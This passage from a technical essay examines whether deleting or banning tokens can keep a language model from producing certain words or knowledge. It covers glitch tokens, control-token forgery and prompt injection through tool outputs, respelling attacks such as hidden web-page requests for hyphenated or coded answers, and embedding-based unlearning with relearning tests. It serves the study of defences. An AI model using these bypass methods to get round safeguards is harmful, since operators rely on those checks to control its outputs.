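| Both rows, or the shared row of a tied model | No | Can't make the model write it | Has to add the rows and repair the tokenizer |
| Nothing, but the software bans the token | Not while the ban is on | Can't make the model write it | Runs the model without the ban |

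Deleting only the input row makes little sense as a safety measure. The model can still output the token, but the software then has no input row to look up for the next step, so it must either stop or split the word into other tokens to continue.

Deleting only the output row gives the full guarantee and does the least damage. The input row for " key" is unchanged, so the model processes prompts as before. A tied model uses one table for both input and output, so this requires making a second copy of the table first. An operator who runs a tied model can get the same result more easily by banning the token.

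Against text-only attackers, banning a token works as well as deleting it, as long as the operator applies the ban to every request. Deletion has the advantage of being built into the model file, so it works even for operators who have never thought about the problem. It also takes slightly more effort to undo. Ordinary fine-tuning can't restore a deleted row of the embedding table, but someone with the weights can enlarge the table first, which took Hewitt one line of code.

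### How engineers remove rows

*The Vocabulary Tax* (November 2026) reduces a Qwen vocabulary to what Thai and English need by keeping 108,232 of 151,936 rows, copying them in their original order into a smaller table and renumbering the tokens. It does the same to every table that has one row per token. Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 have more than two such tables because they also store separate embeddings for individual layers, and these extra tables hold nearly half of the weights. A developer who removed a token's row from only the main input table would leave its embeddings in the extra tables.

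The tokenizer has to change as well. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merge rules. If " key" comes from joining " k" and "ey", deleting it means deleting that rule and any rule that uses " key" to build a longer token. When a later prompt contains the word, the tokenizer stops at " k" and "ey", and the model reads two tokens instead of one. The method always keeps special tokens and single characters, so the tokenizer can still encode any text. Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese text needed between 1.3 and 5.0 times as many tokens after the Qwen vocabulary lost most of its tokens in those scripts.

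Deleting one token can make others unreachable. If the tokenizer builds " keyboard" from " key" and "board", it can't build " keyboard" without " key". The row for " keyboard" stays in the file, but no text can select it. *The Vocabulary Tax* found a median of 828 such orphans, 5% of the kept rows, after trimming by the usual method in 22 languages and four tokenizer families. Because of these orphans, trimming changed how the tokenizers split about twice as much new text as expected from counting the deleted tokens. For German text with Qwen's tokenizer, it changed 7.1% of the text, compared with an expected 2.4%.

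The paper's repair is to put back the missing building blocks, which increases the number of rows by a median of 5.9%. A developer who deletes " key" for safety can't do this, because the building block is the token they want to remove. They have to delete " keyboard" too or leave it as an orphan. An orphan's output row still works, so the model can write " keyboard" as a single token that it could never receive from a user's text.

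Splitting text differently makes it harder for a model to predict. In five of the six small models tested, each percent of text that the tokenizer split differently added about 2.5% to the bits the model needed per character, a standard measure of prediction error. The rescaling from the proof lowered this measure. Where almost all the text still split as before, it fell by 8.0 to 13.8% in SmolLM3, but by at most 2.3% in Llama 3.2 1B. The two models share a tokenizer and lost the same tokens, so SmolLM3 must have been giving those tokens much more probability.

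These drawbacks come from removing tens of thousands of tokens, and deleting just one would rarely have a noticeable effect. A developer who only wants to guarantee that an untied model gives a token zero probability can avoid re-splitting by leaving the input table and the tokenizer unchanged.

### Glitch tokens

Some models already contain tokens with almost empty rows. Developers usually build a tokenizer from a smaller collection of text than they train the model on, and sometimes from a different one. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but nearly absent from the model's training text gets a token that receives hardly any training. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". People call these glitch tokens because models often respond to them with garbled or unrelated text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives the same explanation, and distinguishes glitch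 tokens from unwanted vocabulary that a model has seen too often.

Land and Bartolo searched for glitch tokens in 24 open-weight models. In most untied models, an input row that training never uses stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Training still updates the token's output row, because the softmax includes every token at every step. These updates keep pushing down the logit of a token that is never the right answer, so its logits end up strongly negative, unlike those from a row of zeros.

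They then gave the models repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very probable, and counted a candidate token as confirmed if its probability never reached 1%. Typically, between 0.1 and 1% of the vocabulary was confirmed. The number depended heavily on how well the tokenizer matched the training data. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 confirmed tokens among 999 candidates. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model learned from the same data, had 10 among 993.

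Land and Bartolo also found an extreme case in the Jamba model. Its start-of-text token had clearly appeared in training, but on their test prompts the model never gave it a probability above about 10⁻⁸ as output. A hostile prompt might raise that probability. Deleting the token's output row would guarantee that the model can't output it on any prompt, and almost nothing would be lost, since the model only needs to read this token.

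A developer who zeroes a token's input row but leaves the tokenizer alone would be making another glitch token. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often failed to repeat glitch tokens correctly and then couldn't tell the original string from their own wrong version, or they fell into repetition. If the developer changes the tokenizer so that it splits the word into smaller pieces, the model at least gets pieces it has seen in training. The comparison between glitch tokens and deleted ones is limited, because models never learned much about the glitch token " SolidGoldMagikarp", whereas a model that loses its row for " key" still has whatever its layers learned about keys.

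A missing token can also cause errors if the tokenizer has no suitable replacement. StarCoder2's tokenizer, for example, lacks a token for one of the bytes that can appear in valid text. When the input contains that byte, the tokenizer substitutes the end-of-text token, which is a control token.

### Control tokens

Control tokens structure a conversation. They open and close turns, mark tool results, and start tool calls. The operator's software inserts some of them around messages, and the model generates others. An attacker may try to get them into the input or the output.

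An attacker can put a control token into the input by typing its spelling, which anyone can look up in an open-weight model's files. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 chat tokenizers from the most downloaded models, and every one turned the typed spelling into the real control token. Tokenizers have an option to prevent this, but 56.6% remained vulnerable with it on, because it covers only tokens that the developer has labelled as special, and many markers for tool calls and reasoning don't have that label.

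Deleting the input rows would stop these forgeries but would also stop the operator's software from using the tokens. Yang and colleagues keep each token's row and number and delete only the link from its spelling to its number. They require that E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t, where E is the encoder for untrusted text and C is the set of control tokens. The software inserts control tokens by number, while an attacker's copy of a marker becomes a series of ordinary tokens. As with deleting an output row, the guarantee follows from how the system is built. None of 16,415 variations on the markers produced a control token, whereas 27.3% did without the defence.

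The guarantee covers only the token's ID number, so a model may still react to text that looks like a marker. A forged user turn containing an instruction worked 99.9% of the time with real control tokens and 92.8% of the time when the same text was encoded as ordinary tokens. A misspelled imitation worked equally well. Under the defence, the success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0%.

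Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found larger benefits when the forged markers were in a tool's output. Turning the markers into ordinary tokens cut attack success rates by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. In Qwen3-8B the drop was 8 points, because the model inferred from the text during its reasoning that a new turn had begun. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points.

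The two studies may differ because of how readily their models obeyed the surrounding text. In the first, models followed about 62% of injected instructions that had no markers, so a real control token could add little. When the operator's message told Llama 3.1 8B to treat the user's text as data, the model followed only 4.1% of plain injections but 98.3% of forged turns, which fell to 50.0% when the markers were ordinary tokens. Even then, an attacker could restore the attack in Llama 3.1 by replacing a control token's embedding with that of the nearest ordinary token, and Zhan and colleagues found usable neighbours in three of the four model families.

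Deleting a control token's output row stops the model from writing that token, which protects against software acting on it. vLLM, for example, can end the output as soon as a token with a listed number appears. If an email assistant's software runs a tool only when the output contains the number of the token that opens a tool call, deleting that token's output row means no email can make the assistant run a tool. Step 1 is most useful here, because the harm depends on a number that no choice of words can replace.

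This deletion also stops the assistant from using tools for legitimate purposes, so it suits a developer who wants to publish a chat-only version of an agent model. Tokens that the model only reads, such as those that mark a tool's result, can be removed from the output table with almost no loss. *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a page of documentation for OpenAI's programming tools, uses a ban on the token that ends a text as its example. A model without any token to end its answer continues until it reaches the software's length limit.

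All of this assumes that the software checks token IDs. vLLM can also stop at a string of characters, and an operator may use a program that searches the model's text for a tool call. Qwen3's tokenizer can represent the marker that opens a turn as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and both decode to the same text. If a tool-call marker can also be spelled with ordinary tokens, the model can still write it after the reserved token's output row is deleted, and a program that matches text will run the tool.

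## Saying the same thing with the tokens that remain

A developer who deletes the output row for " Paris" can prove that the model will never write that token. But the model still has many other ways to produce the same letters or give the same answer. The proof therefore doesn't establish the inference in step 2 of the argument for deletion, that the model can't write the word "Paris", or the one in step 3, that it can't say which city is the capital of France.

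### Counting the spellings

A text of n characters can be divided into pieces in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of the n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters either has a cut or doesn't. With its leading space, " Paris" has six characters and therefore 32 divisions, including the whole word as one piece, " Par" and "is", and six single characters.

A model can write only the divisions whose pieces are all in its vocabulary, but that is often most of them. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 of a possible 64 divisions for the word "Tokens" in Llama 2's vocabulary. The maximum is 64 because Llama 2's tokenizer puts a space marker in front of the word, which makes it seven characters long and leaves six places to split it. For their own one-paragraph abstract, they counted more than 10²⁶⁷ divisions.

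A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical tokenization. Models are trained almost entirely on canonical sequences, so they usually write them too, but they can write others. The software that turns a model's output into text joins the pieces, so a reader sees " Paris" whether the model wrote one token or wrote " Par" and then "is". *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) gives the example of "sampler", which a tokenizer might always split into " sam" and "pler", although " s", "ample" and "r" produce the same word. By the paper's definition, a subword vocabulary includes every single character, and vocabularies built on bytes include every byte. So even if a developer deletes all the longer pieces of " Paris", the model can still write it one character at a time.

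### What a ban does to the probability of a word

The probability that a model writes a string x is the sum over all the token sequences that spell it:

P(x) = Σ P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens of one such sequence, the vertical bar means "given that the model has already written", and every probability also depends on the prompt. Deleting a token removes the terms that contain it, and the rescaling described earlier raises others.

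Suppose a model has just read "The capital of France is". It gives " Paris" a probability of 0.90 and " Par" a probability of 0.01. If it does write " Par", the next token is "is" with a probability of 0.80. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Spelling | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 90% | 0% |
| " Par", then "is" | 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8% | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% |
| Either | 90.8% | 8% |

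The ban raises the probability of " Par" from 0.01 to 0.01 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.10. The probability of "is" stays at 0.80, assuming the model would hardly ever have written " Paris" straight after " Par". The ban makes the word much rarer, but someone who asks the question ten times still has a 57% chance of seeing it at least once. The increase is largest when the banned token was most probable. If " Paris" had a probability of 0.99 and " Par" only 0.001, the ban would still raise " Par" to 0.10.

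Geh and colleagues proved that computing a text's exact total probability over all its tokenizations is #P-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for long texts. They estimated the total by sampling instead, and it was never meaningfully higher than the probability of the canonical tokenization alone in the cases they tried. The other spellings therefore hardly matter until a ban removes the canonical one. Then only their small probabilities remain, multiplied by whatever factor the ban produces.

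For a few words, the canonical tokenization isn't the most likely one. Gemma 2B's tokenizer splits " tongueless" into " tong", "uel" and "ess", which accounts for 47% of the word's probability, while " tongue" and "less" account for 52%. For "Hypnopaturist", one non-canonical split has over 99% of the probability and the canonical one has 0.04%. Deleting the token "nop", which is in the canonical split but not the likelier one, would barely change how often the model writes the word.

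The example with " Paris" assumed an ordinary question, but an attacker can also choose the question. Suppose a web page that the model reads contains a hidden request to spell out the answer with hyphens between the letters. The most likely next token is now " P", followed by a hyphen, "a", another hyphen and so on. If the model gives " P" a probability of 0.95 and each of the eight tokens after it 0.99, it writes "P-a-r-i-s" 88% of the time. This answer doesn't use the token " Paris", so deleting that token changes almost nothing. The deleted token still has zero probability, as guaranteed, but the attacker can get the word without it.

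### How a model understands a word in pieces

Writing a word in unusual pieces helps little if the model can't keep track of the word's meaning. Models already process many words in pieces, because no vocabulary has a token for every word. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for where the model puts such pieces together. They trained simple classifiers to identify the token at one position, and the tokens just before it, from the hidden state at that position. The classifiers' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues think the early layers replace information about the fragments with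 a representation of the whole word.

This evidence is indirect, and the signal is noisy. When researchers used it to list the sequences that a model treats as units, 45% of the sequences found in Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text were multi-token words or names. In Llama 3 8B the figure was 5%, although many of the other sequences were set phrases such as "gold medalists".

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) summarises a more detailed account of the process by Kaplan and colleagues (2025). In the first few layers, attention gathers the pieces of a word into the position of its last piece. Feed-forward layers then produce a vector close to the embedding the word would have had as a single token. So if a developer deletes the input row for " Paris" as well, the layers can rebuild a similar vector from " Par" and "is". They can also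 do this when the model itself has written the name in two pieces, so it can go on to mention the Seine as if it had used one token.

Wolf and colleagues measured how much splitting a token affects a model's predictions. They used twenty sentences and the base version of OLMo 2 7B, an open research model. They tested 526 possible splits, each dividing one token in two, and recorded how well the model then predicted a fixed continuation. The median split raised the loss on the continuation by 0.11 nats, making the continuation about 10% less likely. In 39.2% of cases, the split lowered the loss. A few splits raised it much more, the worst by 4.02 nats, which made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

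The damage grows with the number of splits. Cutting the whole input into single characters raised the loss by 7.5 nats on instructions and by 55 on Wikipedia text. But deleting one word's token splits only that word, so the small figures apply to a developer who wants to remove a few words. Splitting a request differently can also make a model less likely to refuse it.

### How often models write in unusual pieces

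Those measurements concern reading. Some evidence about writing comes from a study of prices. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so two customers can pay different amounts for the same text. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate, correct and rephrase short texts. Qwen2.5 7B wrote the same German sentence in 26 tokens on one run and 28 on another, because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

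Across these tasks and a set of mathematics problems, between 5 and 29% of the German outputs of a Llama and a Qwen model contained a non-canonical split, although the models weren't prompted to produce one. These splits didn't reduce quality. Translations scored 0.72 and 0.73 without restriction, and 0.70 and 0.71 when Chatzi and colleagues forced the models to use canonical splits from the point where they had departed from them.

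They also found that an unusual split tends to persist. In longer translations by GPT-4o mini, when a word first appeared in a non-canonical split, the model used that split for every later occurrence in 88% of cases. In the " Paris" example, the 8% applies to the model's first attempt to name the city. Once it has found a spelling that works, that spelling is in the text it reads, so the next attempt is probably much more likely to succeed.

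The rates are far lower if we count tokens instead of whole outputs. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on canonically tokenized answers, and about one in 10,000 of its output tokens then departed from the canonical split. Geh and colleagues found that departures become more common as outputs get longer, and that most occur in code or in languages other than English. A model is therefore least likely to use another split on its own for an English word in a short answer.

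Training can change this. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the model on randomly split answers, up to 92% of the tokens it wrote were non-canonical. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to write in fragments used about twice as many tokens, with only a minor loss of accuracy. Someone who holds the weights can therefore recover a deleted word without restoring its row, by training the model to write it with the remaining pieces.

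These experiments show that models can write words with other tokens and stay coherent, and softmax makes those tokens more likely when the canonical one is banned. That is enough to reject step 2 for any word whose letters are still in the vocabulary. However, none of the experiments removed the canonical token, so they don't show how often a model would respell a word after a deletion.

### Describing a thing without naming it

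Even a ban that covered every spelling would support step 3 only if it left the model no other way to express the meaning. The Italian Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues tests this directly. On each of its 194 cards, the forbidden words are those a player would most naturally use to describe the target.

They tried three kinds of ban. The first was an instruction in the prompt. The second restricted what the model could write, either by banning tokens in advance or by checking each finished word and going back if it was forbidden. For the third, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activations down into separate features, to find the feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word. They then steered the activations away from those features while the model wrote.

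To test whether the descriptions still worked, they gave each one to a judge model that saw neither the target nor the forbidden words. A description succeeded if the target's first token was among the judge's ten most probable next tokens. The results for descriptions by Gemma 3 4B were as follows.

| Restriction | Followed the rules | Success with Gemma as judge | Success with gpt-oss-20b as judge |
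|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Each word checked after writing | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Features steered away | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

With Gemma as the judge, banning the tokens for the most useful words in advance reduced the number of successful descriptions from 48 to 34. Instructing the model to avoid those words instead reduced it to 22. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the model overcautious, while a ban pushes it towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases. Human guessers also did better with descriptions written under a restriction on output, identifying the target from 38% of them, compared with 23% of those written under an instruction.

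The steered model did well with one judge, which Candussio and colleagues take as a sign that it kept its associations with the forbidden concepts. But 44% of its descriptions broke the rules, and it should be easier to guess from a description that uses the forbidden words. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the model can convey without them.

When told to follow the rules, the second model, gpt-oss-20b, did so on 97.4% of cards if it could reason first and on 72.2% if it couldn't. With reasoning, banning tokens in advance lowered the success rate of its descriptions only from 21.6% to 19.6%, as judged by Gemma.

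These success rates are all low, and with one guess instead of ten they were almost always zero. Much of this is due to the judge models. When people wrote the descriptions, other people guessed 85 to 95% of the targets, but neither judge model got above 30% even with ten guesses. The rates therefore probably understate what a human reader would learn from a description, although people also did much worse with the models' descriptions than with each other's.

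A more serious problem for step 3 is that the target word wasn't banned, so a model could give the answer away by using it. gpt-oss-20b without reasoning did so on 17.5% of cards when its tokens were restricted. Such leaks can't explain the comparison for Gemma, which leaked the target on 1.5% of cards both with no ban and with tokens banned in advance. Still, the experiment deleted the target's neighbours rather than the target, which is the word a developer would delete.

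Other versions of the game close this gap. In *Clembench* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, the player giving clues can't use the target word or the related words, and the other player has three guesses. *Playpen* (2025) prints a sample game in which the other player guesses "ordinary" from clues that also avoid "common", "normal" and "plain". This shows what step 3 has to rule out, though one game can't establish a success rate. The task is easier still for a famous city, because "the city with the Eiffel Tower" leaves little to guess.

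### Other languages, codes and programs

A multilingual model can also replace a deleted word with one from another language, such as the Italian "Parigi" for Paris, which a reader can look up. In the Taboo experiment, 6.35% of the descriptions written under a restriction on output switched from Italian, the language of the prompt, to another language, most often English, French or Spanish. The steered model did this in 44.8% of cases. A text-only attacker could also ask for an answer in French. To prevent this, a developer would have to delete the word and any synonyms in every language the model knows.

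An attacker can also define a code in the prompt, for example by having "tulip" stand for Paris and "daisy" for Lyon, and then ask which word stands for the capital of France. The answer "tulip" conveys the fact, and no list of dangerous words would include that word. Proud and Fram's yes-or-no questions about capitals worked in a similar way, since the models never had to write a city's name.

In principle, two tokens are enough to say anything. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sequences of 18 binary tokens, more than the 201,088 tokens in the gpt-oss vocabulary. A model with only "0" and "1" left could therefore express whatever it could before, at 18 times the length. Real models would make mistakes in such a code, especially small models and in long messages. But these mistakes depend on the model's skill at encoding, which improves as models improve, and deleting more words doesn't reduce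 that skill much.

Sometimes other software does the decoding. Web pages can represent any character by its number, so a browser displays `&#80;` as the letter P. If an email assistant writes its replies in this format, the recipient sees "Paris" where the model wrote `&#80;aris`. A ban that applies to the model's output before the browser decodes it will miss the word.

Some harmful outputs need no unusual words. A program that copies someone's private files to a stranger's server and a program that makes backups both open files, read them and send data. The first is harmful because of whose files it reads and where it sends them. Every word needed for the email attack on ChatGPT described earlier also appears in ordinary office work. Deleting "send" would make an email assistant much less useful, and the assistant could still call the same function under another name.

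A model can also write code that assembles a forbidden word. A single line can join "Par" to "is" and print the result, so the whole word appears when someone runs the program but never in the model's own output.

### Banning every spelling

A ban can cover a word instead of a single token if it includes every token that could begin the word, as Candussio and colleagues' ban did. This should be enough, because every spelling of the word has to begin with one of those tokens. For " Paris", the list would include " P", " Pa", " Par" and " Paris", as well as longer tokens such as " Parisian". But the model then also loses every other word that starts with one of those pieces and has no token of its own.

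For the short lists on the Taboo cards, this meant banning an average of 469 of the 262,145 tokens. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", which contains "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), so the ban removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles.

Longer lists do far more damage. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of banning overused phrases on Gemma 3 12B. One lowered the logit of each phrase's first token by 100. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" this way blocks every word that begins with the token "cat". With 8,000 banned words and phrases, GPT-5's rating of the model's writing quality fell from 68 to 28 out of 100. The text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

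Their alternative searches the model's text for banned strings after each new token. If it finds one, it goes back to the token where the string began, multiplies that token's probability by as little as 10⁻¹⁰, and draws again. Because the search matches characters, it finds " Paris" whether the model wrote it as one token or six. At full strength this method removed all the banned phrases, and the writing got slightly better.

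Banning strings this way slows text generation, by 69% with 1,000 banned strings and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases because few people need such long lists and the software goes back only when the model writes something forbidden. An operator who wants to keep a dozen words out of a chatbot's answers would probably find the slowdown acceptable.

So string matching can rescue step 2 for exact strings, but like any ban in the software, it doesn't bind a weight holder.

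Paech and colleagues also trained the ban into the weights. They fine-tuned the model to prefer the acceptable alternatives at the points where the software had gone back. Writing quality stayed about the same, but the model no longer avoided the phrases completely. Their frequency fell by 92% for a list of 2,000 and by 83% for a list of 8,000. As intended, the trained model could still use a banned phrase when a prompt explicitly demanded it. That suits a writing tool, but it would let a text-only attacker get the phrase by asking.

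Exact matching can miss forms of a banned word even within one language. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) examined bans on words in translations from English to Czech. Czech words have many endings, and when a word's dictionary form was banned, the translation model often produced another form. Training the model with word stems instead of full words helped, but the problem persisted in many cases.

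In a test of paraphrasing, researchers banned all but the very common words in a first translation. At the strictest setting, which should have discarded every candidate containing a banned word, 7 to 9% of the banned words still appeared. The count ignored capitalization, so some of these were probably the same word capitalized or split into tokens differently. The translations were also much worse at that setting, and their score for overlap with human translations fell from 46.5 to less than 9.

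A defender can add more patterns to the list, such as other endings, common misspellings, hyphens between letters and translations. Each addition blocks more harmless text, and the defender has to think of each variant before the attacker does. No list can include a code that the attacker invents in the prompt.

The clearest evidence against step 3 comes from a string ban that worked as intended. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a method that stops a model from copying any passage of its training data word for word, even when there are hundreds of gigabytes of data. The models still produced passages that a person would consider nearly identical to the originals, with small changes that got them past the check. This often happened with prompts that weren't designed to evade it. Plausible changes to the style of the prompt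 also got around the filter against copying in Copilot, a programming assistant.

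## Erasing knowledge by editing token embeddings

Deleting the output row for " Ottawa" stops a model from writing that token but leaves its layers unchanged, so they may still encode which city is Canada's capital. Step 4 of the argument for deletion, that the model lacks the ability, therefore needs an edit that changes the knowledge stored in the model. Such an edit could target the input embedding, the row the model looks up whenever it reads a token.

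Such a row might contain facts, which would disappear with it. Or the layers might use the row to find facts stored in their own weights. In that case, changing the row would make the facts hard to retrieve, but they would remain in the weights, and anyone who restored the row could retrieve them again.

### What a row can hold

A fixed list of numbers for each word can hold a fair amount of information about the world. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used word vectors computed only from which words appear together in text. He averaged the vectors for the words in a name and fitted a linear formula to predict where a place is or when a historical figure died. On names left out of the fitting, the formula explained 50 to 59% of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57% in year of death. Formulas that used Llama 2's hidden states explained 88 to 91%. Much of that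 advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

A language model's input embeddings are trained differently, so this result shows only what their rows could hold. Evidence from language models themselves suggests that more of the knowledge is in the layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that few attributes of a subject can be read off at the embedding layer, and that the feed-forward parts of the lower layers supply most of the attributes. Its method for reading the early layers is approximate, but the paper argues that this is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

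Most names don't have their own row in the embedding matrix. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names Barenholtz used into several tokens, typically three, so the layers have to combine these tokens before they can retrieve anything about the name.

### Subtracting part of a row

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that unlearning is easy to reverse partly because most methods edit the layers and ignore the embeddings. Their method, EMBER (short for "embedding erasure"), tries to remove only the part of each token's embedding that concerns the unwanted topic.

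To remove knowledge of Harry Potter, EMBER starts with 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about Harry Potter and 300 from the rest of English Wikipedia. It collects every token and records whether it appears only in the Harry Potter sentences, only in the others, or in both.

It then arranges the tokens' embeddings as the columns of a matrix A and approximates that matrix as a product of two others:

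A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z, written zᵢ, is a feature, meaning a direction that several embeddings share. The number Yᵢₜ is the amount of feature i in token t. The smaller of the study's two models has 100 features and the larger has 200. The program finds Z and Y by solving for one while holding the other fixed, then swapping. After each update of Y, it keeps only the largest 1% of the numbers for each feature and sets the rest to zero, so each feature has to describe a small group of tokens, which might be names from the books.

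Next, EMBER scores how specific each feature is to the topic:

ρᵢ = (average of |Yᵢₜ| over topic-only tokens) / (average of |Yᵢₜ| over neutral-only tokens)

Another language model checks each feature that scores above 2. It first describes what the feature's tokens have in common, without being told the topic, and then judges whether the description fits Harry Potter. Suslik and colleagues separated these steps because a model that knew the topic might connect a word like "magic" to Harry Potter even if the feature was about something else. On average, 1.7 features per topic passed this check in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger.

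Finally, EMBER subtracts the chosen features from the embeddings:

eₜ ← eₜ − δ × Σ Yᵢₜ zᵢ, summed over the chosen features

Here eₜ is the embedding of token t and δ (delta) sets the strength of the edit. EMBER edits a token only if it is topic-only and contains at least one chosen feature. This was at most 174 tokens per topic, or 0.14% of the vocabulary. The random choice of neutral sentences affects which tokens are edited, because a single mention of Prince Harry among them would exempt the token "Harry".

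Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and the program has found one feature shared by words from the books, z₁ = (0, 2, 1), and another shared by British men's names, z₂ = (3, 0, 1). The embedding of "Harry" contains some of each, plus a remainder that the features don't explain:

0.5 × (0, 2, 1) + 1 × (3, 0, 1) + (0, 0, 0.5) = (3, 1, 2)

The embedding of "Hogwarts" contains twice the first feature, none of the second, and a remainder of (0.5, 0, 0). With δ = 1, the edit does the following:

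| Token | Before | Harry Potter part | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harry" | (3, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0.5) | (3, 0, 1.5) |
| "Hogwarts" | (0.5, 4, 2) | (0, 4, 2) | (0.5, 0, 0) |

The row for "Harry" still points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, while the row for "Hogwarts" shrinks to a ninth of its length. The "Harry" row loses its link to the books but still marks a British man's name, and in "Prince Harry" the word "Prince" supplies the rest of the meaning. In "Harry Potter", the link to the books is probably gone from "Potter" too.

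Suslik and colleagues saw this behaviour in Gemma after combining EMBER with an edit to the layers. The model could still describe Prince Harry as the Duke of Sussex and identify the Roman emperor Septimius Severus, who shares a name with Severus Snape. But when they asked who the main character in Harry Potter was, it requested more context.

However, the method works best with δ well above 1. In tests with values from 0.5 to 200, erasure improved steeply up to a δ of about 50 in Gemma and levelled off between 50 and 100 in Llama. In the small example, even δ = 10 turns "Harry" into (3, −9, −3), which points strongly away from Harry Potter instead of merely lacking it. There would be no reason for a model never trained on the books to contain such a row. How far a real row moves depends on how large its Harry Potter part was.

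### Eighteen topics and two models

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The 18 topics included Harry Potter, golf, the Second World War, uranium and heroin. For each topic, Suslik and colleagues tested the models on 50 questions with four options each, so guessing would get about 25% right. They also asked about neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels.

They first compared EMBER on its own with two cruder edits to the same tokens. One replaced each embedding with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, and the other added random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's change to that token.

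| Edit to the embeddings | Gemma, removed topic | Llama, removed topic | Llama, neighbouring topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| Replaced with the average | 62.8% | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| Noise added | 62.2% | 76.9% | 90.6% |
| EMBER | 49.4% | 45.8% | 85.4% |

Suslik and colleagues conclude that the direction of the edit matters, because the cruder edits spread their changes over directions unrelated to the topic. This explains the result of adding noise well, but it is a poor explanation for the result of averaging. Replacing a token's row with the average removes everything specific to that token, so no other edit to the row could remove more of any facts stored there. Yet Llama still answered 69.6% of the questions correctly after this edit. EMBER's further reduction to 45.8% must come from how the new rows affect the rest of the model, and the large values of δ are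 a likely cause.

They then added EMBER to methods that edit the layers. One was RMU, which moves activations on the unwanted topic in a random direction, so that later layers receive something like noise. RMU trains only a few layers and leaves the embeddings unchanged. A second term in its training objective keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Another method, CRISP, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active on the topic but not on neutral text, and fine-tunes the model to suppress them. A third method applies a similar factorisation to the feed-forward parts of the layers, and combining it with EMBER gives the full factorisation method.

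They tested relearning by fine-tuning each edited model for two passes over on-topic paragraphs that left out direct answers to the test questions. Accuracy for Llama was as follows.

| Method | After the edit | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| Full factorisation method | 29.1% | 35% |

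Before relearning, RMU looked equally good with and without EMBER. The unedited Llama scored 59 points above guessing. After relearning, the edited model had about 75% of that margin with RMU alone, 37% with RMU and EMBER, and about 17% with the full factorisation method. Adding EMBER helped less in Gemma, where it cut accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

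The full method lowered Llama's accuracy on neighbouring topics from 92.4 to 76.4%, and from 79.3 to 56.1% when it had to write the answers itself. Most of this loss came from the edit to the layers. Adding EMBER to any of the three layer methods improved accuracy on neighbouring topics, perhaps because the layer edits could then be gentler. When the models had to write their answers, adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP slightly raised accuracy on the removed topic. With RMU, Llama's accuracy on that topic rose from 4.2 to 8.1%, compared with 67.1% in the unedited model. Adding EMBER to the factorisation method lowered it from 10.7 to 6.7%.

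The relearning results are the best evidence that embeddings matter for lasting removal, but they don't establish erasure. The experiment had no comparison model trained without the topic, so we don't know whether such a model would also reach 35% after training on the same paragraphs. The attack was also mild and used a single learning rate. Fine-tuning moves each weight a little at a time, so two passes may be too few to restore a row that EMBER has moved far, a problem an attacker could avoid by replacing the rows outright.

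### Failing to read a word

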